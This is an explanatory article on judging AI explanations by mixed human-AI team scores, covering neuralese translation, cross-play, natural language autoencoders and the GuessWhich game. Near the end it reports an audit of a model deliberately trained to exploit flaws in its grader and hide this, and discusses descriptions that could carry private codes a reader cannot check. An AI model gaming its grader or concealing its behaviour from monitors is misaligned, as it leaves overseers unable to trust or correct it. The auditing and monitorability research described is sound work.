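# Judging AI explanations by how well mixed human-AI teams play

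## How a team's score can test an explanation

Researchers sometimes use cooperative games to test explanations of AI systems. They give a person an explanation and have that person play with the system. If the two do better than they would have without the explanation, it counts as adequate. Researchers have used card games, trivia contests, cooking simulations and simple guessing games with pictures. In each game, a person and an AI agent form a *mixed team* that shares one result, the *team score*, such as points, dishes served, guesses needed or time taken. An *explanation* here is anything shown to a player that conveys what a partner means, believes or will do, or which rules it is following. Examples include a glossary, a highlighted word and a list of the partner's rules.

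A person and an AI agent are each steering a car that must cross the same junction, and neither can see the other's car. The agent can send messages, but it learned to communicate by training with another agent, and each message is a list of 64 numbers. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) built a dictionary that pairs messages of this kind with short English phrases. If the person had such a dictionary, how could anyone tell whether it was a good one?

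### What "adequate" can mean

The dictionary might be *faithful*, meaning true of the agent. In a faithful dictionary, if a vector's entry reads "entering the junction", the agent sends that vector when it enters the junction and seldom at other times. A dictionary can be faithful even if nobody reads it, and researchers can check whether it is by comparing it with logs of the agent's states and messages.

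The dictionary might also give its reader true beliefs about the agent, such as where the other car is or what it is about to do. Researchers can test this with a *comprehension probe*, a set of direct questions about the agent that they mark separately from the game. Or the dictionary might simply make the person drive better, with fewer collisions and less waiting.

A faithful dictionary may not help a driver. If an entry gives the other car's position in coordinates, the driver may not be able to make sense of them in the second before a crash. Even a driver who knows exactly where the other car is gains nothing from knowing it if that car always gives way. A false dictionary, meanwhile, can prevent collisions. If it translates every message as "I am coming through at full speed", a person who believes it will brake at every junction. Andreas and colleagues anticipated this problem. They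 write that a translator that aims only to get the right action from the listener might have to "lie". They matched messages by the beliefs they produce because they wanted users to end up with true beliefs.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviews 97 papers with user studies of explanations and treats understanding and human-AI collaboration performance as separate measures. Explanations raised people's sense that they understood the model, but the effects were mixed when researchers tested understanding objectively, for instance by having people predict the model's output. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites earlier work which found that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve human understanding.

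Team play directly measures only better action. A researcher may infer from a higher score that the person held more accurate beliefs, and from those beliefs that the explanation was true of the agent. Each inference needs an argument that nothing else could have produced the gain. The dictionary that frightens people into braking shows how that argument can fail for both inferences.

### With minus without

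The basic measurement is a subtraction:

gain = mean team score with the explanation − mean team score without it

Both sides of the comparison must have the same game, the same kind of player and the same AI *policy*, the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it has observed. If the people with the dictionary are also better drivers, or play with a more careful version of the agent, the difference in scores will include the effect of those advantages as well as the dictionary's.

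Guo and colleagues formalize this test for people who make decisions with AI advice. Let *B* be the expected payoff of people who see the case, the AI's prediction and an explanation of it, and let *B*₀ be the expected payoff of people who see only the case and the prediction. They call the difference *B* − *B*₀ the behavioral value of the explanation. If people are randomly assigned to see the explanation or not, this difference is an average treatment effect, the same quantity that a drug trial estimates. The definition also applies to a game if the team score replaces the payoff.

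An explanation can lower a team's score. In one experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, people judged whether beer reviews were favorable, and an explanation that covered both possible answers lowered their accuracy by about two percentage points. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which gave people an explanation. The explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

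To work out how large the gain could be, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal reasoner who already knows how every signal goes with every state of the world. They prove that this reasoner gains nothing from an explanation computed from the case and the prediction, because the explanation adds no information to them. People who do gain from such an explanation gain because they know less than the ideal reasoner or cannot work out as much. For example, an ideal reasoner would have no use for the dictionary, because they would already know which vectors go with which positions of the car, but a newcomer lacks that knowledge.

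Researchers can also use the ideal reasoner to work out the most an explanation could raise the score. They can compare the best possible score for a player who uses the signals with the best possible score for one who ignores them. If the two are close, no explanation can help a sensible player much, and researchers learn little about the explanation from finding no gain. The junction where the other car always gives way is a game like this, so it would be a poor place to test a dictionary.

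A positive result has a different weakness, as the second experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed shows. People had to spot fake hotel reviews. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13) among people who saw highlights on the words that had weighed most in the model's prediction, and by 7 points (3 to 10) among those who saw highlights on random words. Random highlights explain nothing about the model, so a good part of the gain from the real ones may have had little to do with what they conveyed. Perhaps highlighting just makes people read more carefully. Comparing an explanation only with no explanation cannot rule this out, so a test of understanding needs further control conditions.

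### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations of explanations into three levels by how close they come to real use. *Application-grounded* evaluation tests real users on the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, and the researcher assesses the diagnoses. *Human-grounded* evaluation tests people on a simpler task, so that laypeople can take part and the experimenter can control the difficulty. Typically, people see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, which makes the exercise a comprehension probe. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and instead uses a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated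 the proxy.

How to classify a team-play test depends on who plays and why. In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) tested explanations in Quizbowl, a trivia game that thousands of students play every year, and they call their study application-grounded. This seems fair for the enthusiasts among their players, who already play the game and want to win. A driving game that exists only for the experiment is a simplified task, even when real people play it. If a *human proxy*, a model fitted to human data, replaces the person, the test belongs to the level of evaluation without people. Much of the testing in *Translating Neuralese* is of this kind.

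*Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026), which argues for evaluating human-AI teams rather than AI systems alone, proposes using proxies for quick screening and keeping real participants for systems close to deployment. It gives this advice because proxies built on language models probably underrepresent fatigue, bias and the variety of real users. That is a serious gap when testing explanations, because tired or hurried readers are the most likely to misread an entry.

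Doshi-Velez and Kim regard a gain on the real task as strong evidence, because that task is what the system is for. Similarly, a gain in a game is strong evidence about that game. Applying the result to a hospital requires showing that the game preserves what matters about the hospital, and they list the design of such simplified tasks among the field's open problems. Besides comparing results with and without the explanation, they recommend measuring how much an explanation written by a person helps another person with the same task. For the dictionary, this baseline would be a phrasebook written by someone who had watched the agent drive for a week.

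### Who speaks, and what gets explained

In the junction example, the AI speaks and the person listens. The roles can also be reversed, so that the person types a phrase and a translator turns it into a vector the agent can use. Andreas and colleagues tested both directions. A good score in the reversed arrangement is evidence that the translator works, but the person may still understand very little about the agent. In longer games, both players act as well as communicate, so the person learns about the partner by watching it, with or without an explanation. The gain from an explanation may shrink as the game goes on because players who started without one catch up.

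What is being explained also varies. It may be a single message, in which case the explanation is a *translation*. It may be a prediction, as in the Quizbowl study, where the computer teammate shows its guesses and the evidence for them, and the person decides when to answer. It may be a whole policy, as when a partner shows the rules it follows. Or it may be a *convention*, a shared rule for reading more into an action or message than its literal meaning. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes how this happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. When one player tells another that a certain card is red, the other plays it, because there would be little reason to mention the card unless it could be played. A convention works only if both sides follow it, so explaining the partner's convention to the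 person also puts it into effect.

A gain in one of these arrangements is weak evidence of a gain in another. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) examined 53 experimental papers that all used the term "human-AI teaming" and found five distinct types of team. One difference was whether members worked in sequence or all at once. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings transfer freely between the types. For example, a dictionary that helps in a task with a single message and a single guess might be useless in a car moving at thirty miles an hour.

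### How the partner treats strangers

The agent, treated so far as fixed, also determines much of the team's score. In a two-player game like chess, where one side's win is the other's loss, an agent with an optimal strategy is guaranteed a minimum result against any opponent. A cooperative game has no such guarantee, because the same agent may play very well with one partner and very badly with another. Bard and colleagues stress that the value of an agent's policy in Hanabi depends critically on the policies of its teammates.

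Researchers measure this by changing the partner. In *self-play* an agent plays with copies of itself, in training or in testing. In *cross-play*, agents from separate training runs or different methods play together without having trained together. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two agents A and B in a two-player game as the average over both seatings:

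cross-play(A, B) = ½ × [score(A first, B second) + score(B first, A second)]

The gap is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score. A large gap means that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions they formed in training, which no outsider, including a human partner, could guess.

Two research problems grew out of this. One is *ad hoc teamwork*, the problem of building an agent that cooperates well with unfamiliar partners it cannot train with beforehand. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) illustrates it with several bystanders who run to help a cyclist who has fallen in a park. They share a goal, but they have never met, may not share a language, and do not know who has a phone or first-aid training. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) reduces the problem to three assumptions: the agent has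 had no chance to coordinate in advance, it cannot change how its teammates behave, and all of them share an objective. Researchers have since studied the problem in language models, and *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) presents a benchmark in which models must cooperate in ordinary language without an agreed protocol.

Stone and colleagues also proposed a test for comparing two agents as teammates. The tester draws a team that can do the task, replaces a random member with one of the agents, and records the team's score. The tester then puts the rival agent in the same place, with the same teammates and task, and repeats the comparison with many teams. The agent with the higher total is the better team player. A test of an explanation instead keeps the agent the same and changes what the person knows about it. If both change at once, the tester can't tell which change affected the score.

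*Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of finding a training method that produces agents able to cooperate the first time they meet. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) imagine designers who build agents separately, such as cars from different firms that will meet on the road. The designers can agree on a training method but not on the strategies it produces. In the pure form of the problem, agents have no time to learn about their partners during play, whereas work on ad hoc teamwork is usually about such learning. Hu and colleagues also assume that the partner's designer built it to work with strangers. Mirsky and colleagues still class zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork. A human partner fits the broader problem of ad hoc teamwork better, since no designer trained the person for the occasion.

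Hu and colleagues propose Other-Play, a method that trains an agent to do well with a partner who may have settled every arbitrary choice differently. In practice, researchers test such methods by pairing an agent with one trained by running the same code from a different random starting point. Wolski and colleagues checked whether this makes Other-Play look better than it is by also varying details of the code, as separate programmers would. The added variation made no real difference in the one game they tried, where the average score was 4.89 for partners from the same version of the code and 4.85 for partners from different versions.

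An agent's training method can affect a mixed team's score even when nobody explains the agent to the people playing with it. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play Hanabi with two agents and told them nothing about either. The agents scored about the same when paired with copies of themselves, but people scored clearly higher with the one trained by Other-Play.

A small game from the same paper shows how this affects a test of an explanation. Two players who cannot confer each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they score nothing. The levers look alike except for their point values. An agent trained in self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 point with its own copy. With a stranger who also picks one of the nine, it matches one time in nine and averages 0.11 points.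 An agent trained by Other-Play pulls the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that two strangers can both single out.

Telling a person which lever the partner pulls gives them a true explanation that anyone can understand. With the self-play agent, it raises the average score from 0.11 to 1, a gain of 0.89. With the Other-Play agent, a person who has already worked out that the odd lever is the only sensible one to coordinate on scores 0.9 with or without the explanation, so the gain is zero.

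## Translating the private messages of trained agents

The two cars at the junction come from a driving game that Andreas and colleagues used to test their dictionary. Each agent is a neural network with a memory that it carries from one step to the next. At every step the network receives its observations, its memory and the other car's latest message, and computes a value for each possible move, a new memory and a message to send back. The designers assign no meaning to the 64 numbers in a message. Two copies of the network play together, and training adjusts it to raise the reward they share. Because a message enters the other network as ordinary numbers, the training algorithm can trace a good or bad result back through the message and adjust how the sender produces it.

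Training can produce any code that raises the reward. One pair of cars might report exact coordinates at every step, while another might only announce when they enter and leave the junction. A person looking at the numbers can't tell which code the cars are using. Andreas and colleagues call such a code "neuralese".

### Two sets of recordings and no bilinguals

A program that translates French into English can learn from documents that exist in both languages. No such documents exist for neuralese, and nobody speaks both it and English. Andreas and colleagues had only two separate sets of recordings, one of agents playing with agents and one of people playing with people. For the driving game, they paid pairs of online workers to play 382 games. Players were told that they were driving in thick fog with another car on the road, and that they could talk to its driver. Each message could be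 one to three words long.

One could still match the two sets by situation, by taking the positions in which agents send a certain vector and choosing the phrase people use most often in those positions. This picks the phrase *h* that maximizes p(*h* | *r*), where *r* is the vector. Andreas and colleagues used this method, which they call "direct", as a baseline. It goes wrong when people and agents talk about different things. Their slides give the example of people who say "not sure". If drivers say that in many different positions, the direct method may choose it as the translation of a vector that gives the car's exact location.

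### Matching beliefs

Their own method relies on the idea, from the study of meaning, that two messages mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation. A driver who hears "going north" will think some positions of the other car more likely and others less. A vector, which is a list of numbers, can do the same for the agent that receives it. Both messages produce a probability distribution over the same set of situations, so one can measure how far apart the distributions are.

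Let *x* be the speaker's situation, *y* what the listener can see, and *z* the message. By Bayes' rule, the listener's belief after the message is

β(*x* | *z*, *y*) = p(*z* | *x*) p(*x*, *y*) / Σ p(*z* | *x*′) p(*x*′, *y*)

where the sum runs over every situation *x*′ the speaker might be in. A situation gets a high probability if it is common and if a speaker in it would be likely to send this message. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance between the belief β that the original message produces and the belief β′ that the translation produces:

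KL(β ‖ β′) = Σ β(*x*) log [β(*x*) / β′(*x*)]

The divergence is zero when the beliefs are identical. It is moderate for a vague translation, which allows the true situation along with several others, and infinite for a translation that rules out the true situation.

The same phrase may tell a listener more in one place than in another, so the full criterion is an average:

*q*(*z*, *z*′) = E[ KL(β(*z*, *y*) ‖ β(*z*′, *y*)) | *z*, *z*′ ]

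The average covers the situations in which speakers use the two messages. A vector's translation is the phrase with the smallest *q*, and the same rule turns a phrase into a vector.

Adding up every possible pair of situations would take too long, so Andreas and colleagues estimate *q* from samples:

1. Draw a situation for the speaker and an observation for the listener from the game.
2. Keep the listener's observation and draw other situations that the speaker could have been in.
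3. For the true situation and each alternative, estimate how likely an agent would be to send the vector and how likely a person would be to say the phrase. One network, trained to imitate the agents' messages, supplies the estimates for the vector. Another, fitted to the recordings of people, supplies those for the phrase.
4. Rescale the vector's probabilities so that they add up to one, and do the same for the phrase's. These are the two beliefs. Compute the divergence between them.
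5. Repeat for many draws and average the results, giving more weight to draws in which both messages were likely.
6. Do this for every phrase on the list and keep the one with the lowest average.

The list is short. For driving, it contains every message that people sent more than three times. The translator can't compose new sentences, so it returns the closest phrase on the list even when none fits the vector.

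People also differ from one another in how they describe things. Some drivers give their position on the map, and others give it relative to something else. Andreas and colleagues prove that if one group's phrases match the agents' messages exactly, and no other group uses those phrases, the belief criterion will translate the messages into them, however rare they are. The direct method would favor whatever most people say.

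### A false word that wins the game

Matching beliefs is one way to define a good translation. Another is matching behavior, so that the listener does what a listener who understood the original would do. A small game from Andreas and colleagues shows that these definitions can lead to different translations.

The speaker privately receives one of three equally likely shapes: a large triangle, a large hexagon or a small octagon. The speaker's language has a name for each. The listener's language has only two words, "few" for the triangle and "many" for the hexagon and the octagon, which have more sides. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or one marked "small", and the team wins if the lever matches the shape's size. Suppose she pulls "large" when she hears "few" and "small" when she hears "many". No other rule would win more often with her own language.

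The translator has to choose a word for "hexagon":

| Shape | If "hexagon" becomes "many" | If "hexagon" becomes "few" |
|---|---|---|
| Large triangle | hears "few", pulls "large", wins | hears "few", pulls "large", wins |
| Large hexagon | hears "many", pulls "small", loses | hears "few", pulls "large", wins |
| Small octagon | hears "many", pulls "small", wins | hears "many", pulls "small", wins |
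| Wins | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

"Many" is true of the hexagon. A listener who hears it gives the hexagon a probability of one half, so the divergence from the speaker's meaning is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Changing her rule can't raise her win rate above two in three, because "many" covers one large shape and one small one. "Few" is false of the hexagon, and the divergence is infinite because the listener becomes certain that the shape is a triangle. She still pulls the right lever, because triangles are also large.

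Anyone who judged the two dictionaries by team score would therefore choose the false one. Playing more games would only make the false dictionary's lead more certain. A developer who tuned a translator to maximize the team score would end up with the same false translations. Andreas and colleagues accept that matching behavior would still be the natural choice for someone who only wanted people and agents to work together well.

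Part of the trouble is that the game rewards the listener only for knowing the size. Suppose she had to name the shape instead, and guessed at random between the hexagon and the octagon when she heard "many". With the truthful dictionary she would be right about the triangle every time and about each of the others half the time, averaging 2 wins in 3. With the false dictionary she would call every hexagon a triangle, and the average would fall to 1.5 in 3. In this version the team score ranks the dictionaries correctly, because the listener can't win without the belief that the message should give her.

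### How much reward a truthful translation can lose

The truthful dictionary lost one game in three. Andreas and colleagues prove a limit on such losses for a simple class of games. The speaker sends one message, the listener takes one action, and the team receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on what the two players observed and on the action. The listener is rational in the sense that she takes the action with the highest expected reward, given what she believes. If the translations have a divergence *q* of at most *D*, then

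expected reward with translation ≥ expected reward with a shared language − √(2*D*)

The proof, in an appendix, uses Pinsker's inequality. If the divergence between two beliefs is *D*, their probabilities for any event differ by at most √(*D*/2). With rewards between 0 and 1, a mistaken belief can therefore lead the listener to underestimate the best action's expected reward by up to √(*D*/2) and overestimate another's by the same amount. She may then choose the other action, losing at most 2√(*D*/2) = √(2*D*). The proof also treats the listener's own observation as independent of the message. That holds in the shapes game, where she sees nothing before the message arrives, but it need not hold when both players look at the same pair of pictures.

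If *D* is 0.02, translation lowers the reward by at most 0.2 points. To halve that limit, the divergence has to fall by three quarters, to 0.005. At *D* = 0.5 the limit reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, so the bound is uninformative from there on. In the shapes game, just failing to tell two equally likely shapes apart already gives a divergence of 0.69 and a limit of 1.18, while the actual loss is a third of a point. The proof doesn't cover the driving game, because that game takes many steps and its rewards go above 1. Andreas and colleagues offer the result as intuition about idealized games.

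For judging explanations, the direction of the bound matters more than its size. The bound guarantees that a listener with nearly correct beliefs will score nearly as well as one who shares the speaker's language, but a high score does not guarantee nearly correct beliefs. With the word "few", the team loses no reward even though the divergence is infinite.

### Model listeners and replayed drivers

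Andreas and colleagues tested the method on the driving game and on two referring games, in which a speaker must get a listener to pick one of two objects. The first referring game used colors, and its English words came from a large set of color names that people had supplied. The second used photographs of birds, and its phrases were the 50 most frequent two-word sequences in people's descriptions. Some of the color translations are plausible. The best-scoring words for one vector were "magenta", "hot" and "rose", and those for another were "olive", "puke" and "pea".

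The belief test measures how well a listener understands a translated message. The listener receives the message and two possible situations, and must say which one the speaker was in. Random guessing scores 0.50. In the referring games, this task is the same as the game, so the result is also a team score.

Hardly any of this involved live people. When an agent spoke, the listener was a human proxy, a simple regression model that scored how well the words in a message fitted each situation. Andreas and colleagues report that it matched real people's judgments 83% of the time for colors and 77% for both birds and driving. When a person spoke, the words came from the recordings and an agent listened.

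| Share of correct guesses | Colors | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent, no translation | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Recorded person to model listener, no translation | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Agent to model listener, direct method | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Agent to model listener, belief matching | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Recorded person to agent, direct method | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
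| Recorded person to agent, belief matching | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Belief matching beat the direct method in every game and in both directions. For colors, the model listener did slightly better with translated neuralese than with people's own words, 0.86 against 0.83. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the agents had found a better way to describe colors than people had, and that the translation preserved it. They may be right, but the model listener disagrees with human judgment about one time in six, so a three-point difference in its scores is weak evidence. The agreement figures (0.83, 0.77 and 0.77) also equal the model listener's scores with recorded speakers. "Agreement" may therefore mean only that the model picked the object the human speaker had in mind, in which case nobody compared it with human listeners.

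Andreas and colleagues also ran a behavior test in the driving game, replaying complete recordings of human drivers next to an agent. The replayed driver made the same moves and sent the same words whatever the agent did or said. A translator turned the words into vectors for the agent, which had to reach its goal without a collision. The test therefore measured how well the agent could use translations of human messages. Nobody read a translation of the agent's messages, so the result is not evidence that the dictionary would help a person understand them.

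| Driving game | Reward | Share of games completed |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed person and agent, random translation | 1.35 | 0.64 |
| Replayed person and agent, direct method | 1.49 | 0.67 |
| Replayed person and agent, belief matching | 1.54 | 0.67 |
| Two agents, no translation | 1.93 | 0.71 |
| Two people | not reported | 0.77 |

The pair completed 64% of its games when phrases were turned into vectors at random, and 67% with the best translation. If each rate comes from one run of the 100 games held back for testing, chance could easily move it by five points, so the three-point gain is little evidence that the translation helped. Even two agents that shared a language completed only 71%. Messages apparently matter little to whether a game gets finished, perhaps because the two routes often don't cross at a bad moment. Good and poor translations will therefore produce nearly the same completion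 rate in a game like this.

The translators differ somewhat more in reward. It rose from 1.35 with random translation to 1.54 with belief matching, about a third of the way to the two agents' 1.93. But most of the rise came with the direct method, and belief matching added only 0.05. In the belief test in the same direction, from human words to the agent, the direct method scored 0.45, worse than guessing, and belief matching scored 0.61. Belief matching gave the agent some idea of where the other driver was, while the direct method gave it no usable idea, yet the share of games completed was the same with both.

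### Putting a language model's activity into words

Andreas and colleagues thought the method could apply whenever one network encodes something for another to decode. One can treat the two networks as players in a communication game and ask what beliefs the code produces. A follow-up, *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017), compared people's messages with a network's by which objects each message picked out. The messages agreed on nearly 90% of decisions about individual objects, although the network had trained without any language data.

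Researchers now try to translate the *activations* of large language models, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, each list has 3,584 numbers. Language models don't send their activations to a partner in a game, so there is no existing team score that a translation could improve, and developers have had to find other tests.

Some evaluations compare the translation with a known answer. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) measures how closely a tool's answers about an activation overlap with reference answers. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains models to answer questions about another model's activations. In one demonstration, the other model plays Taboo, where it must lead the user to a secret word without saying it, and the oracle has to reveal the word. Taboo is a cooperative game,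 but the test measures whether the oracle finds the word, not whether it helps the user win.

A tool can sometimes pass tests of this kind without translating anything. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) shows that on some existing tests a model can answer from the original input text, without access to the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a related problem in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and then answers from that text. In both cases, a correct answer shows what the model was reading, which the researcher already knew, but not what the model was doing with the text.

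*Natural language autoencoders* avoid the need for known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together at the AI company Anthropic. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the English and tries to rebuild the activation. The main score is the fraction of variance explained:

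1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the average activation)

Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same measure.

This is a kind of team score, because the verbalizer and the reconstructor succeed or fail together. But both are networks that trained with each other, so the score has the weakness of self-play and shows only that the description works for one familiar partner. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that an outside reader will learn anything true. Suppose the verbalizer swaps the words "copyright" and "trademark", and the reconstructor swaps them back before it reads. Every reconstruction stays exactly as good, but anyone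 who reads the description of a trademark dispute will think it concerns copyright. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue more generally that a sentence can carry enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

Something close to this has happened in practice. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, whose figures Denamganaï reports, describes an experiment that began training from a verbalizer that made implausible claims. The finished autoencoder explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for a standard one. Judges found 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one, which is also low.

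Besides measuring reconstruction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways. To look for a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French before reconstruction, and the score fell only slightly. They also checked claims about the input text and found many false ones, at a rate that stayed roughly flat through training. For example, a description of a passage on Korean history might get the dynasty right but name a source that isn't in the passage. Finally, they tested whether editing a description could change a model's output. When a model was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description included this, they changed the word to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the activation from the edited text, and used the difference to steer the model. It then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This is evidence that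 the description was true of something in the model, regardless of how a reader would interpret it.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) evaluates each claim separately and compares the original reconstructor with an independent one, which amounts to a cross-play test. Denamganaï also used an outside reconstructor from an autoencoder built for a different model. On descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B, it distinguished true descriptions from false ones no worse than the original reconstructor did. On descriptions of Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor did better on some tests, which suggests private conventions.

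The main experiment in the same work comes close to the belief test of 2017. A language model wrote a short true account of a conversation, then made up to eight false versions by changing one or two claims. Automated readers had to rank the true account above the false ones after reading the autoencoder's description of an activation from that conversation. Since some accounts look true even to a reader with no evidence, Denamganaï also gave each reader a description from a different conversation and used that score as a floor, much as random highlights served as a control in the hotel-review experiment:

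gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

When the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, readers with access to the description or the activation closed 58% to 74% of the distance from the floor to a perfect score for Qwen2.5-7B, so they could tell which conversation it was. When the alternatives were altered versions of the true account, a language model reading the description closed only 12% of the distance for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. The same reader closed 92% to 100% when given the transcript, so the task itself was easy. The reconstructor had learned from descriptions that needed to lead back to one activation but did not need to rule out false accounts of the same conversation.

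A further test concerned whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which could not be determined from the transcript. Denamganaï determined this by running the model again without the hint. A simple linear classifier could tell from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and automated readers recovered little from them.

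None of these tests had a person play with the model for a shared score, and the readers in Denamganaï's experiments were programs standing in for people. An audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues comes closest to judging translations by whether they help someone do a job. An AI investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that grades its answers, and to hide this. The investigator succeeded if its report identified the cause of the odd behavior. In a typical successful run, it got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the descriptions of the activations at that point, where the behavior was described as a known bias of the grading system.

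With the descriptions, the investigator could find the cause without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. The descriptions also raised its success rate when it could search all of the training data. They did not help when it could search only the pretraining documents, because those described the flaws outright and the search alone worked well. As in a game, this test compares success with and without the explanations, but the investigator was not a person, and it was investigating the model rather than working with it. The investigator could also succeed with descriptions that were wrong in many details, as long as they pointed to the right suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking any hypothesis by other means.

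## Referring games with live human partners

In the color and bird games from *Translating Neuralese*, a program played the listener, which had to pick out the described object. When a person plays the listener in a game like these, a correct choice probably means that they understood the description, unless something else gave the target away.

### Nine questions about a hidden picture

Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, had people play GuessWhich, a game in which an AI sees a secret photograph and a person has to find it in a pool of similar ones. Both start with a one-sentence caption written by a captioning program. The person makes a first guess from the caption, then asks the AI nine questions, such as whether the picture contains people, and guesses again after each answer. When the questions run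 out, the person clicks on photographs one at a time until they find the secret one.

The AI came in two versions. The imitation-trained version had learned to reproduce the answers people gave in a large collection of conversations about photographs. The game-trained version began as the same network, then practiced the guessing game with a questioner bot while training adjusted both bots to improve the guesses. With practice, the questioner's ranking of the secret picture among about 10,000 improved from roughly 1,000th to roughly 500th.

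For the games with people, the researchers chose ten pools that looked moderately difficult and recruited online workers to play one game with each pool. With each version of the AI, 28 workers finished all ten games, for a total of 560 games. Workers earned $5 for the ten games, plus up to $1 for correct guesses along the way and up to $2 for finding the picture in few clicks at the end. Nobody could play more than ten games, because earlier work had found that people predict an AI's answers better as they get used to it.

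The main measure, *mean rank*, is the average number of final guesses a person needs. Someone who needs 1, 2 and 9 guesses in three games has a mean rank of 4. *Mean reciprocal rank* averages one divided by the number of guesses, which gives (1 + 1/2 + 1/9) / 3, or about 0.54. A player who needs four guesses every time also has a mean rank of 4, but a mean reciprocal rank of only 0.25. Mean reciprocal rank gives the most credit for being right on the first guess and hardly distinguishes 19 guesses from 20.

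People needed 6.86 guesses on average with the imitation-trained version (95% confidence interval ±0.53) and 7.19 with the game-trained one (±0.55). The mean reciprocal ranks were 0.27 and 0.25, each ±0.03. Neither difference was significant, and a test on the ranks gave *p* = 0.44.

The two versions also did about equally well as players gained experience, except in the fifth game, where the imitation-trained version was slightly ahead. Their results stayed similar as the questions went on. The figures for each round are rough, though, because players named only one photograph per round and the researchers estimated the rest of the ranking from how much the other photographs resembled it. Players rated the two versions about the same for accuracy, fluency and four other qualities.

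### A private code or a coarse game?

Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that progress in games between machines does not seem to predict progress with people. One possible reason is that the two bots developed a private code while practicing, as agents in self-play often do. But the researchers also ran the game with bots asking the questions, and those results suggest a different explanation. The table gives the mean rank for each pairing, where lower is better.

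| Who asks the questions | Imitation-trained answerer | Game-trained answerer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Imitation-trained bot | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Game-trained bot | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The game-trained questioner did equally well with either answerer. If the bots had a private code, the game-trained answerer should have helped this questioner most, because the two had practiced together. Most of the improvement came from changing the questioner, which repeated itself less after practice and asked more about what was visible. In the games with people, a person replaced the questioner, so those teams lacked the bot that had improved most.

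The experiment was also too imprecise to detect the small gain the answerer might have brought. If the two results with people are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1.1 guesses in favor of the imitation-trained version to 0.4 in favor of the game-trained one. The largest gain any bot got from the new answerer was 0.3 guesses, so people could have gained as much without the experiment showing it. The real uncertainty may be larger, because the 280 games with each version came from only 28 people and the same ten pools. The null result is therefore poor evidence for a private code, and it doesn't show that the practice was useless to people.

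Another difficulty is that a pair of bots can get a high team score by relying on the picture's caption, while one bot tells the other almost nothing. In *Examining Cooperation in Visual Dialog Models*, Mironenco, Kianfar and colleagues (2017) rebuilt the imitation-trained pair and damaged one source of information at a time. With nothing damaged, the questioner's prediction after ten rounds was closer to the secret picture than to 92.6% of some 40,000 candidates. Replacing the caption's words with random ones lowered this score to 52.5%, close to chance. Doing the same to every answer lowered it by only 0.8 points, and replacing the answerer's picture with noise lowered it by 0.4. The undamaged pair had scored 93.1% after the first round, so the next nine questions added nothing.

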